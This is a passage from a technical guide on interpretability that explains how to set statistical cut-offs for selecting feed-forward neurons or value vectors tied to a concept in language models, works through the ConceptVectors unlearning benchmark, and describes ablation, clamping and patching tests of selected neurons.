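A cut-off is easier to reuse across models if it is expressed in standard deviations. The researcher takes each value vector's score for the target, subtracts the mean across all value vectors and divides by the standard deviation. A score of 4 is then four standard deviations above the mean, whether the raw scores are typically 0.01 or 10.

Duan and colleagues used this kind of cut-off for directions taken from feed-forward outputs, not for single neurons. They ran each model on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and extracted the main directions in which each layer's outputs differed. After projecting each direction onto the vocabulary, they calculated what share of its top tokens appeared on a list of offensive words. They kept a direction if its share exceeded

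mean + *α* × standard deviation

with both statistics taken over the directions from all layers. They set *α* to 1 for Qwen3-4B and GPT-J-6B, and to 2 for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B.

The selection step was tested by removing the chosen directions from the feed-forward weights, with and without first filtering them by score. In Qwen3-8B, the toxicity of the output fell from 0.452 to 0.253 with filtering and to 0.298 without it. Removing the directions also did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text when they were filtered first. This is good evidence for using some cut-off, but it doesn't show that 2 is a better choice than 3.

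Such low values of *α* would not work for single neurons, because there are many more candidates. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a cut-off of 2 would admit about 2.3% of the candidates, which is about 7 of 300 directions but about 8,000 of the 352,256 value vectors in Llama-2-7B.

The researcher also has to choose whether to calculate the mean and standard deviation for each layer or for the whole model. Suppose a model has two layers of equal size, each with a mean score of zero, and their standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.03. The standard deviation over both layers is about 0.022.

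| Vector | Score | Standard deviations in its layer | Standard deviations in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first layer | 0.05 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| In the second layer | 0.08 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

With a cut-off of 3, the layer-by-layer calculation selects only the first vector and the whole-model calculation selects only the second. The whole-model calculation is suited to finding the largest direct effects. The layer-by-layer calculation is better at finding unusual neurons in layers where all the scores are small, but it tends to select some vectors from every layer, including layers unrelated to the concept.

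### How many vectors pass by chance

In a normal distribution, about 0.135% of values lie more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. Llama-2-7B has 352,256 output vectors, so about 476 would pass this cut-off even if no neuron had anything to do with the target. The second column of the table gives this number for higher cut-offs.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal distribution | Heavier-tailed distribution |
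|---|---|---|
| 3 | 476 | about 2,070 |
| 4 | 11 | about 630 |
| 5 | 0.1 | about 230 |

These figures count only positive scores for a single token. In a gated model, strongly negative scores can also matter, and counting them doubles the figures. The figures grow much more if the search covers every token. Llama-2-7B has about 11.3 billion combinations of a value vector and a token, and about 3,200 of them would exceed 5 standard deviations by chance.

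Real scores usually have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so extreme values are more common. The third column shows the effect using Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, scaled to the same standard deviation. At a cut-off of 5, more than 2,000 times as many vectors pass as under the normal distribution.

Differences in the lengths of value vectors can produce heavy tails even if the model has no neurons for the concept, because a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads has heavy tails. If a few hundred value vectors are five times as long as the rest, many of them will have extreme dot products with almost any token. The normal calculation is therefore useful mainly for ruling out cut-offs that are too low. A cut-off of 3 is too low for a search of this size even under the most favourable assumptions, but a vector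 that passes 5 still needs checking.

### Comparisons with random vectors and other tokens

A more realistic estimate of the number of chance matches comes from scoring artificial vectors in exactly the same way as the real ones. For each layer, a program draws as many random vectors as there are value vectors, and gives them the same mean and covariance, which describes how the entries vary together. If the ranking uses dot products, it then rescales each random vector to the length of a real one. Finally it scores them against the same target and counts how many pass. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

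| Cosine cut-off | Real vectors | Random vectors | Estimated share due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 0.08 | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 22 | 0 | close to zero |

A researcher who can accept one wrong neuron in ten would choose a cut-off of 0.08 here. The estimate applies to the group and doesn't identify which seven vectors passed the cut-off by chance. Using several random draws makes the estimate steadier, particularly at high cut-offs, where the counts are small.

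Matching the covariance makes this comparison stricter than the one in Geva and colleagues' experiment. It may be slightly too strict, because neurons that do promote the concept also contribute to the covariance.

The other approach keeps the real value vectors and changes the token. For each neuron, the researcher compares the score for " coffee" with the scores for, say, 1,000 tokens that are about as common, because rare and very common tokens behave differently. McCormick (2025) found that the closest matches to a vector are often tokens with a high bias, positive or negative. The most negative biases belong to word fragments and very rare tokens such as "RandomRedditor", so comparing an ordinary word with them would not be very informative. The researcher can remove another source of error by also matching the lengths of the unembedding vectors or scaling them to equal length.

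The probability that " coffee" scores higher than all 1,000 comparison tokens on a neuron by chance is 1 in 1,001. At that rate, about 352 of the 352,256 neurons would pass the test by chance. Using more comparison tokens reduces this number, but only until similar tokens run out, so the test works best in combination with a cut-off on the score itself. If " tea" is among the comparison tokens, a neuron for drinks may fail the test because " tea" scores slightly higher than " coffee", so it makes sense to leave out words related to the target.

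### The token's place in the vector's own list

The rules so far compare neurons with one another, but a researcher can also check how highly the target ranks on a single neuron's list of tokens. Geva and colleagues did this by hand to find neurons that could make GPT-2 less toxic. They searched the top 30 tokens of every value vector for words such as "safe" and "peace", then chose ten vectors with coherent lists.

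This rule does not depend on the scale of the scores, and it excludes vectors that raise the target along with thousands of other tokens. However, the average number of neurons that pass per token is fixed, whatever the model has learned. Llama-2-7B has 352,256 value vectors, so their top-50 lists contain 17.6 million entries in all, an average of 550 for each of the 32,000 tokens. Finding 500 neurons with " coffee" in their top 50 is therefore no evidence that the model has 500 coffee neurons. Even if the list is cut to the top token alone, the average is 11 neurons per token.

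A stricter rule requires the token to be the neuron's highest-scoring token and the neuron to be the token's highest-scoring neuron. In GPT-2 Large, neuron 892 in layer 31 has a much higher dot product with " an" than any other neuron, and the model predicts " an" more often as that neuron's activation rises. But a neuron that has an unusually high score for " though" also promotes " however", so its activation predicts " though" less reliably. Rules that require exclusive matches help find neurons tied to a single token, but they can miss neurons that promote a wider concept.

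A score relative to the neuron's other top tokens has the same weakness. One version divides the target token's probability by the average probability of the neuron's 100 most likely tokens. If a neuron promotes 100 words for drinks equally, each gets a ratio of 1, the same as if the neuron gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability.

Standard deviations can also measure how far a token stands out within one neuron's list. Avrahamy and colleagues split neurons into simpler directions and tried cut-offs of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations to decide which tokens belong to each direction. The best combination of settings used 4. They judged the settings by how much the directions differed from one another and how well the directions reconstructed the neuron, not by whether the selected tokens were related. If scores were normally distributed across a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, about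 eight tokens would lie more than 4 standard deviations from the mean by chance. A score of 4 is therefore unremarkable for the top token in a list, which is selected for being extreme.

### Kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how strongly a neuron singles out a few tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues calculate it from a value vector's scores for the whole vocabulary:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

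Subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a kurtosis of zero. The fourth power makes extreme scores count heavily, so a vector has high kurtosis when a few tokens score far from the rest.

They compared random neurons with the concept vectors that Hong and colleagues had found in a staged search of Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Concept vectors are value vectors with a single clear theme, and damaging one makes the model worse at producing knowledge about its theme. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

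Kurtosis also reflects something the model has learned. In OLMo-2-7B, the median was close to zero before training and rose sharply early on, most in the middle layers (around 15 to 20) and the last ones. A single cut-off for the whole model would favour those layers, which is a reason to use percentiles within each layer.

Kurtosis is a useful but weak filter. In Llama-2-7B, a cut-off at the 90th percentile would keep about 1,100 of the 11,008 neurons in each layer but lose half of the concept vectors, because their median kurtosis is at that percentile. If a layer had ten concept vectors, about five would be among the 1,100 neurons kept. Some of the others may have clear themes that nobody has verified, but a reader would still have to go through them all. The comparison is also partly circular, because concept vectors have clear patterns in their token lists, and a list in which a few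 tokens stand out is often easier to read.

The formula itself makes some mistakes likely. Suppose a vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and all the scores follow a standard normal distribution except for these:

| Tokens that stand out | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 10 words for drinks, each at 10 standard deviations | about 2.8 |
| 1 glitch token at 20 standard deviations | about 4.8 |
| 500 past-tense verbs, each at 3 standard deviations | about 0.3 |

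The single meaningless token produces the highest kurtosis, and the broad grammatical theme is barely noticeable, so researchers should leave known glitch tokens out of this calculation too.

Kurtosis also doesn't indicate which tokens stand out or in which direction. A neuron that strongly suppresses drink tokens has the same kurtosis as one that promotes them equally strongly. Skewness, which uses the third power instead of the fourth, is positive when the extreme scores are mostly high and negative when they are mostly low, so it can separate these two cases. To find neurons that promote " coffee", a researcher can use kurtosis to narrow down the candidates but still needs each candidate's score for that token.

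### Judging the token list

People can recognize themes that no formula captures, such as the one linking "disconnected" and "connect" in the Llama-3.2-1B example. But they also find themes in meaningless lists, as Geva and colleagues' annotators did with random vectors.

Careful readers can also disagree about where a theme ends. Geva and colleagues chose ten vectors by hand as promoting safe, harmless ideas. The top ten tokens for one vector include "thank", "thanks" and "apologies". Those for another include "free", "fit", "legal", "und", "leg" and "pless". Some of these are positive words, but a stricter reader might have rejected the second vector.

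Automatic grading makes it possible to judge every neuron. Geva and colleagues joined each vector's top 30 tokens into a text and scored its toxicity with Perspective API. They then sampled ten vectors that scored below 0.1, although any text below 0.5 counts as non-toxic. This cut-off doesn't require the tokens to share a theme, so a list of random word fragments could also pass. The grader has to measure the property the researcher wants, and here low toxicity was a poor measure of whether the tokens included kind words.

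A language model can answer a more specific question about each list, such as whether at least five of the top 30 tokens are drinks. Naming the concept in advance leaves less room for inventing a theme. Mixing in lists from random vectors, without telling the model which they are, shows how often it accepts meaningless lists. If it accepts 2% of them, about 7,000 of Llama-2-7B's value vectors could pass by chance, so this check works better on a shortlist than as the first step.

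Filters that remove uninformative lists need checking too. McCormick replaces a list with the words "(high bias)" if its tokens' total bias exceeds a threshold, but acknowledges that this may also hide vectors that really represent commas or words like "the".

### Six vectors and eight rules

The six vectors below are invented. The target is the token " coffee", whose unembedding vector has length 1. "Ratio" is the score for " coffee" divided by the average score of the vector's top 100 tokens. The average score is zero in every layer, and the standard deviation over the whole model is 0.04.

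| | Top tokens | Dot product | Cosine | Standard deviations (layer) | Standard deviations (model) | Rank of " coffee" | Ratio | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coffee, Coffee, espresso | 0.30 | 0.30 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 12 |
| B | tea, beer, juice | 0.21 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4 | 1.8 | 8 |
| C | unrelated words | 0.36 | 0.03 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 900 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D | cup, mug, breakfast | 0.045 | 0.09 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 40 | 1.0 | 3 |
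| E | glitch tokens | 0.14 | 0.07 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 25 | 0.7 | 30 |
| F | Java, Python, code | 0.11 | 0.11 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 12 | 1.5 | 6 |

Each rule selects a different set:

| Rule | Vectors selected |
|---|---|
| Three highest dot products | A, B, C |
| Cosine of at least 0.10 | A, B, F |
| At least 3 standard deviations above the layer's mean | A, B, C, D, F |
| At least 3 standard deviations above the model's mean | A, B, C, E |
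| " coffee" in the vector's top 10 | A, B |
| Ratio of at least 2 | A |
| Kurtosis of at least 5 | A, B, E, F |
| A reader finds a theme related to coffee | A, B, D |

Only A passes every rule. B fails only the ratio rule, because it also promotes other drinks. C has the highest dot product because it is 12 times as long as the target's unembedding vector, but it raises 899 other tokens more than " coffee". D has a relevant theme but a small score, so it passes only when compared with its own layer or read by a person. E has high kurtosis because of glitch tokens.

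F's theme is programming, and it promotes " coffee" probably because "Java" can mean either a programming language or coffee. F should be kept if the aim is to find what raises the logit of " coffee", but left out if the aim is to find neurons that represent drinks.

For a first search, it is sensible to set a high cut-off in standard deviations, using random vectors as a guide, and then check the token list of each remaining vector. The first step takes little enough compute to run on the whole model and removes almost every vector, and the second removes vectors like C and E. Cosine similarity is the safer score for the first step if some value vectors are much longer than others. This search can still easily miss neurons like D, so a short list does not prove that the model has no other neurons for the concept.

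### Reporting several cut-offs

No cut-off is correct in general, so results are more convincing if they hold at several. Suppose a researcher finds that most of a model's " coffee" neurons are in its last five layers. If this is true at 4, 5 and 6 standard deviations, it probably doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off. If it is true only at 4, where chance matches are more common, it may just reflect a wider spread of scores in the late layers.

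For each cut-off, a report should give the number of vectors selected and the number expected from random vectors. It should also state the target direction, the type of score, whether the mean and standard deviation come from each layer or the whole model, and how the search treated negative scores. Researchers who plan to test the neurons by changing them should choose the main cut-off before seeing the results, so that they can't pick the one that happens to give the largest effect. Publishing the scores of the top few thousand vectors takes little space and lets others apply a different cut-off without repeating the search.

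## A complete search worked through: from 352,256 vectors to 105

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B for value vectors that each promote a single topic. They wanted to test unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model forget something, such as private or copyrighted material. Researchers usually test these methods by asking the model questions, but a model can stop giving an answer even if the weights behind it have hardly changed. To check the weights, researchers need to know where a concept is stored. Hong and colleagues published the vectors they found as the ConceptVectors benchmark.

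They went through the vectors' token lists and named the concepts they found, rather than starting from a chosen token. Both models have the same number of neurons, so the two searches began with the same number of candidates.

| Vectors remaining | Llama-2-7B-chat | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 352,256 | 352,256 |
| After the filter on average score | about 246,600 | about 246,600 |
| After GPT-4's rating, review by hand and the choice of layers | 130 | 245 |
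| After the noise test | 105 | 180 |

### From token lists to candidates

The first filter used only arithmetic: Hong and colleagues averaged each value vector's scores across all the tokens in the vocabulary. They then sorted the vectors in each layer by this average and dropped 30%, presumably those with the lowest averages.

GPT-4 then rated the 200 highest-scoring tokens of every remaining vector, about 49 million tokens for each model. It scored each list from 0 to 1 for how strongly the tokens centred on one specialised topic, and named the topic. The prompt told it to be very strict and to exclude commonsense knowledge. The researchers then read the lists that scored above 0.85. They kept a vector only if its concept was concrete and specific and GPT-4's definition of the concept matched their own.

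They also restricted the collection to middle and upper layers, because the themes in early layers were usually broad, such as Italian culture, or grammatical, such as plural verbs. The final vectors come from layers 12 to 27 in Llama and 8 to 28 in OLMo. These are three of them:

| Concept | Model, layer and neuron | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Llama, layer 20, neuron 10,513 | Harry, Pot, Hog, Ministry, Herm, wand |
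| Netflix | Llama, layer 19, neuron 4,820 | Net, streaming, fli, Prime, watch, buffer |
| Olympic Games | OLMo, layer 25, neuron 5,516 | Olympics, medal, Rio, Tokyo, athletes |

About one in 1,900 of the Llama vectors that passed the first filter became a candidate. Geva and colleagues' annotators found patterns far more often, but they needed only four related tokens out of 30 and could count grammatical patterns. A neuron that promotes words for everyday drinks would have easily met their criteria but might have failed GPT-4's test for a specialised topic.

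Almost all of the selection therefore depended on judgements about token lists. Hong and colleagues don't report how many vectors scored above 0.85, so we can't tell how much of the selection GPT-4 did and how much the human reviewers did. They also don't report checking GPT-4's ratings against lists from random vectors.

The paper also lists concept vectors for Harry Potter, McDonald's and the Olympics in five other models, including Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Qwen-1.5-72B.

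### The filter on average score

Hong and colleagues describe the average score as a sign of how strongly a vector promotes a specific concept. It is weak evidence of that, because softmax ignores any amount that a neuron adds equally to all the logits. The average also barely responds to a few high scores. Suppose two vectors have these scores in Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens:

| | Scores | Average score | Effect on the probabilities |
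|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 5 for ten Harry Potter tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.0016 | Large |
| Vector B | 0.01 for every token | 0.01 | None |

The filter ranks B above A. With a coefficient of 1, and ignoring the final normalization, A multiplies the probability of each Harry Potter token relative to other tokens by about 148, while B changes nothing.

The ranking also depends on the mean of the unembedding vectors. Centring these vectors, by subtracting their mean from each one, leaves all the model's output probabilities unchanged, as Stollenwerk and colleagues note. But it would also give every value vector an average score of zero, so the filter could not rank them.

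Even the sign of the average is arbitrary. Both models have gated layers, so the sign reversal that Gerstner and Schütze describe can turn an average of 0.01 into −0.01 without changing what the neuron does. The filter could therefore keep a neuron in one version of a model and drop it in an equivalent version.

The damage is limited because the filter only removed vectors. Each remaining vector still had to pass GPT-4's rating, the review by hand and the noise test, so a high average alone could not get it into the benchmark. But if the average score is unrelated to whether a vector has a clear theme, the filter removed about 30% of the vectors that would have become candidates, or about 56 in Llama and 105 in OLMo. The true number could be higher or lower, since the average may correlate with something that matters, such as a vector's length.

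Rating a sample of the rejected vectors would give an estimate. The sample would have to be large, because at the rate found among the other Llama vectors, 20,000 rejected vectors would contain only about ten candidates. Kurtosis would have been a better basis for the first filter, since Avrahamy and colleagues found that it is unusually high for these concept vectors.

Reading only the top 200 tokens probably missed some vectors too, because the concept that a gated neuron promotes can be at the bottom of its list. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) describes a later method for erasing concepts that checks both ends of the token list. The method uses sparse autoencoder features, but the same change would be easy to make in a search of value vectors.

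### The noise test

A readable list doesn't show that the model uses the vector when it writes about the concept. To test whether it does, Hong and colleagues damaged one candidate at a time by adding normally distributed noise (mean 0, standard deviation 0.1) to each of its entries, leaving all other weights unchanged. They had tried standard deviations from 0.05 to 1 and found 0.1 large enough to disrupt answers about the concept.

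GPT-4 wrote ten simple questions about each concept, such as who Harry Potter's best friends are. The model being tested answered these questions, and questions about five other concepts, before and after the damage. Hong and colleagues compared the two sets of answers with BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. A vector passed if the score for the other concepts was more than 0.2 higher than the score for its own concept. A vector that scored 0.95 for other concepts and 0.70 for its own would pass.

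BLEU here measures how closely the wording matches the model's earlier answer, not accuracy, so a correct answer gets a low score if it is worded differently, and a wrong answer gets a high score if the model gave the same one before.

Even after a strict rating and a review by hand, 25 of the 130 candidates in Llama (19.2%) and 65 of the 245 in OLMo (26.5%) did not have the expected effect. A search that stops at the token lists should have at least as high a failure rate, and probably a higher one if its rules for accepting a list are looser.

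### What damaging one vector does

These are the average BLEU scores for the vectors in the test portion of the benchmark, which contains 90% of the concepts:

| Text compared before and after the damage | Llama-2-7B-chat | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about the vector's concept | 0.532 | 0.331 |
| Answers about five other concepts | 0.947 | 0.786 |
| Continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs about the concept | 0.617 | 0.317 |

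One vector makes up less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, but damaging it changes about half of the wording in Llama's answers about the concept and very little in its other answers. When Hong and colleagues damaged a randomly chosen concept vector instead, as a control, the score for the original concept stayed close to 1, so the effect depends on which vector they damage.

The selection explains only a small part of the gap between the first two rows. It contributes because every vector in the benchmark had already shown a gap of more than 0.2. But even if the rejected candidates had shown no gap, the average gap over all the candidates would be about 0.33 in both models, compared with 0.42 and 0.46 for the selected ones.

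It is harder to say what the damage removed. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the damaged and original vectors averaged 0.194. Random noise is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so if it is *r* times as long as the original, the similarity is about

1 / √(1 + *r*²)

which gives an *r* of about 5. The test therefore replaces the value vector with a mostly random one that is five times as long. Whenever the neuron is active, it now adds a large meaningless vector to the residual stream. For OLMo the similarity was 0.045, so the noise was more than 20 times as long as the original. This may be why answers about other concepts changed more in that model.

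A neuron could pass this test without promoting its concept if it were strongly active on questions about the concept and mostly inactive on others. The noise would then disrupt answers about the concept, whatever the original vector contributed. The random control doesn't rule this out, since a vector for another concept would probably be inactive on those questions. The concept vectors do tend to be active on questions about their own concepts. In a sample of ten from Llama, their coefficients averaged 2.50.

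The damaged model's answers also suggest general disruption more than a loss of only the targeted knowledge. When asked about the Deathly Hallows, the model repeated the letter R dozens of times. A model that had lost only its knowledge of Harry Potter would be more likely to give a fluent wrong answer. With the vector for Amazon Alexa damaged, the model still correctly described what Alexa does but could not name the speaker.

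The noise test is good evidence that these neurons take part in producing text about their concepts and have little effect on text about other topics. The token lists add evidence about what the neurons contribute. To test that contribution directly, a researcher could set a neuron's value vector to zero, or add noise of the same norm to a neuron that is just as active on the same questions but has an unrelated token list.

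*Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used a method that did more harm to other concepts. After adding the noise, the researchers also trained the damaged vector to make the model worse at predicting text about the concept. Scores for other concepts were only 0.534 in Llama and 0.447 in OLMo, while scores for the target concept were similar to those in the later version. The 2025 method description includes only the noise, although an appendix still mentions the training step.

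### What unlearning changes in these vectors

Hong and colleagues used the benchmark to test ten versions of existing unlearning methods. The table shows five of them on Llama, with the damaged vector for comparison. Overlap is the share of distinct tokens across the old and new top-200 lists that appear in both.

| Method | Cosine with the original vector | Overlap of top tokens | BLEU, target concept | BLEU, other concepts |
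|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO+KL, output matrices only | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, maximum entropy | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Noise in one vector | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference trains the model to predict articles about the concept less accurately while trying to preserve its predictions on other text. DPO trains it to prefer text about a different concept, and NPO+KL trains it away from its original responses. RMU disrupts the model's internal states when it processes text about the concept. All four methods changed the answers about the concept far more than the noise did, but they barely changed the concept vector, which kept about 198 or more of its top 200 tokens. They also changed answers about other concepts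 nearly as much.

MEMIT edits weights directly to remove a list of facts. It changed the concept vector more, partly because the researchers applied it to the layer containing the vector and the three layers before it, but most of the top tokens remained.

This version of NPO+KL could change only the output matrices, which hold the value vectors. The model's answers changed a great deal while the concept vector hardly did, so the change must have come from small adjustments to many other value vectors. Keeping the concept vector intact is therefore not enough to preserve the model's answers.

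Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for what had changed instead. They used DPO and gradient difference to unlearn ten of the benchmark's concepts in each model, then restored parts of the original model, five neighbouring layers at a time. Their recovery score is 1 if the logits return to their original values and 0 if they are no closer than before. Restoring the value vectors scored below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more.

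They conclude that retraining leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it. The first result fits this because the value vectors had barely changed, so there was little to restore. The second is less direct evidence about concept vectors because the benchmark has none in the last three layers of either model. Coefficients in those layers also reflect the original model's computation in earlier layers, so copying them restores much of its final answer.

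### What the benchmark leaves out

Hong and colleagues chose concepts for which a single vector is easy to find and has a clear effect. They acknowledge that the search may have missed other concept vectors and that, by design, it excludes concepts with no such vector. The counts of 105 and 180 vectors therefore don't estimate how many concepts the models represent, or how many have a dedicated neuron.

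Even when a concept is included, its vector may hold only part of the model's information about it, and may also encode something else. Other feed-forward neurons and the attention layers can store the rest, which would help explain why damaging one vector left about half of the wording unchanged. Hong and colleagues suggest that models may store rarer knowledge in a less obvious way.

The later method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a group that includes two ConceptVectors authors, doesn't rely on one vector per concept. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split value vectors into features, then removes a concept's features from every vector that contains them strongly. On eleven concepts, five of them from ConceptVectors, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about the concept to 7.7% of its original level, while accuracy on similar topics stayed at 87.6%. These figures aren't directly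 comparable with those from the noise test, which used different models and measures, but they show that a concept can be removed quite selectively even when it is spread over several neurons.

Hong and colleagues suggest a shorter search for researchers who already have a concept in mind. The researcher lists keywords for the concept, finds the value vector that gives them the highest probabilities, and applies the noise test to it. This replaces GPT-4's reading of about 246,600 lists with a single ranking. But a ranking always has a top vector, even if no vector promotes the concept, so the result depends much more on the noise test.

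## Testing selected neurons by intervention

A static score is computed from the weights alone. A neuron can score highly for " coffee" and still be inactive wherever the model might write the word, and later layers can counteract what it adds. To find out whether the neuron affects the model's output, a researcher has to run the model on text and, for most tests, change the neuron's coefficient during the run. Each test in the table supports a stronger claim than the one above it.

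| Question | What to measure | Control | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the neuron active where the concept occurs? | Its coefficient just before the concept's words and elsewhere | Other neurons in the same layer, on the same text | Reading only the texts with the highest coefficients |
| Does removing it make the concept less likely? | Probability of the concept's tokens, with and without the neuron | Random neurons matched for layer, length and activity | Using random neurons that are mostly inactive |
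| Does raising it make the concept more likely? | The same probability at higher coefficients | Matched neurons that add a vector of the same length | Clamping far outside the natural range |
| Does the change spare other outputs? | Predictions on unrelated and closely related text | The same change to the matched neurons | Testing only text about the concept |

### When the neuron is active

A value vector affects the prediction of the next token, so the coefficient to record is the one at the token just before the promoted word. In "a cup of coffee", a neuron that promotes " coffee" should be active at "of".

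It helps to measure both how often the neuron is active before a token and how often that token follows when the neuron is active. Suppose " coffee" comes next at 100 positions in a million-token text, and the neuron is active at 90 of them and at 9,000 other positions. The neuron is active before 90% of the occurrences of " coffee", but " coffee" follows only about 1% of the time when it is active. The 20 texts with the highest coefficients might all be about coffee, so reading only those would miss the other 9,000 positions. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) cites earlier research in which the same neuron seemed to respond to different things in different datasets. Sampling texts from the whole range of coefficients, and from several kinds of text, reduces this risk.

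Activity alone doesn't show that the neuron promotes the concept. A neuron could activate when the model is about to write "coffee" and then lower that word's logit, as depletion neurons do.

### Removing the neuron

The simplest way to remove a neuron is to set its coefficient to zero. But if the coefficient is usually about 0.5 on all kinds of text, later layers may rely on that constant contribution, and zeroing it would disturb the model's processing of any text. Setting the coefficient to its average removes only the part that varies with the text. Adding noise to the value vector, as in the test of concept vectors, also introduces a large new contribution.

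The choice of control neuron matters most in this test. A neuron adds a vector whose length is the size of its coefficient times the length of its value vector. If the selected neuron has a coefficient of 2 and a value vector of length 3, it adds a vector of length 6. A randomly chosen neuron with a value vector of the same length might have a coefficient of 0.05 and add a vector of length 0.15. Removing the selected neuron would then have the larger effect even if its direction had nothing to do with coffee.

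An experiment in *NEAT* shows how much a neuron's activity can matter. Removing the ten most active neurons in GPT-2 Large left the average probability of the last word in ten sentences at 0.007, compared with 0.987 after removing the ten neurons with the longest value vectors. Neither ranking used information about a concept. In Yu and Ananiadou's tests, however, removing the most active neurons slightly raised the probability of the right answer, so researchers have to measure the control's effect on the same texts.

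A control can use 20 neurons from the same layer with value vectors of similar length and coefficients of similar size on the test texts, but near-average scores for the target. If the selected neuron were no different from these, it would have the largest effect of the 21 only about 5% of the time. A removal that changes nothing is weaker evidence, because later layers may compensate.

### Raising the coefficient

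Before raising a coefficient, a researcher should record its values on ordinary text. A value that the neuron exceeds at one position in a thousand is high but natural. Far above that range, the result says little about the model's normal behaviour, as the final normalization makes clear. If *x* is the rest of the final state and *m* grows very large, then

(*x* + *mv*) / size(*x* + *mv*) → *v* / size(*v*)

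Clamping a neuron to an extreme value makes the text's contribution *x* disappear. For a neuron in the last layer, the logits then approach the value vector's own scores, so the clamping reproduces the top of its token list. A random vector would also force the model to output its top tokens. The experiments that clamped the "dog" and "California" neurons at up to 500 in either direction are open to this objection unless such values occur naturally.

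### Effects on other text

Perplexity is the usual check on how an intervention affects other outputs. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can barely change when the damage is narrow. If one token in 1,000 becomes 100 times less likely and nothing else changes, perplexity rises by only about 0.5%. A test of a coffee neuron should therefore include text about tea and breakfast as well as unrelated text. If " tea" loses as much probability as " coffee", the neuron probably promotes drinks in general.

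### The neuron for " an"

Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large passes some of these tests. Two researchers found it in 2023 while studying how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. They had difficulty finding a prompt for which the model clearly preferred " an". The one they used describes picking a pear from a pear tree and then climbing an apple tree, and the model gave " an" a 64% probability as the next word.

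"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" multiplied the residual stream by the output vocabulary matrix after each layer and tracked the logit of " an" minus that of " a". The difference jumped after the feed-forward part of layer 31. The paper then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. It changed "apple" to "lemon" in the prompt, so that the model preferred " a", and copied in values from the original run. Copying the output of layer 31's feed-forward part restored 49% of the original logit difference. Copying the coefficient of neuron 892 alone restored 50%, so the layer's other neurons added nothing overall.

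This intervention is well designed because the model itself had produced the new coefficient on a nearly identical sentence. But the difference between the two logits can grow because " an" rises or because " a" falls, and the static scores help to distinguish these cases. The neuron's dot product with " an" is far higher than any other neuron's in the model, although a few others also score fairly high. Its highest-scoring tokens include " an", "An", " An" and "an". A search by projection would therefore have ranked this neuron first, and the researchers had found it by a different method. That is encouraging for projection, though it is only one neuron.

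To test whether the coefficient predicts " an" more generally, they ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text and grouped the positions by the neuron's coefficient. The share of positions where " an" was the top prediction rose somewhat unevenly with the coefficient and reached 100% at the highest values. GPT-2 Large made " an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times, although the token occurred about 12,000 times.

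The patching result comes from one pair of sentences, and the result on 10 million tokens is a correlation. Removing the neuron throughout that text would have tested whether the model generally depends on it to predict " an" and shown how the removal affects other tokens.

Neo and colleagues extended the search to neurons for many other tokens, which they call next-token neurons. They scored each neuron by its highest dot product with any token and took the top 40 in each of GPT-2 Large's last five layers. For each of these neurons, they picked the 20 texts out of 10,000 where its coefficient was highest, then looked for attention heads (units within a layer's attention part) that helped to activate it. One head activated a neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as".

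GPT-4 described when each head was active, then used the description to predict the head's activity on new texts. The average score was 0.575, and guessing would give about 0.5, so most descriptions were poor. Descriptions for randomly chosen neurons from the same layers tended to do worse, but these neurons were not matched for length or activity.

Neo and colleagues also removed the heads. The predicted token became less likely, and the drop was larger on texts where the head had been active. This difference was statistically clear, but the drops were small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest that similar heads, or backup heads in later layers, compensate for the removed ones. The experiment tests what activates the neurons, so it adds only indirect evidence that the neurons themselves affect the output.

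### Ten vectors against toxic language

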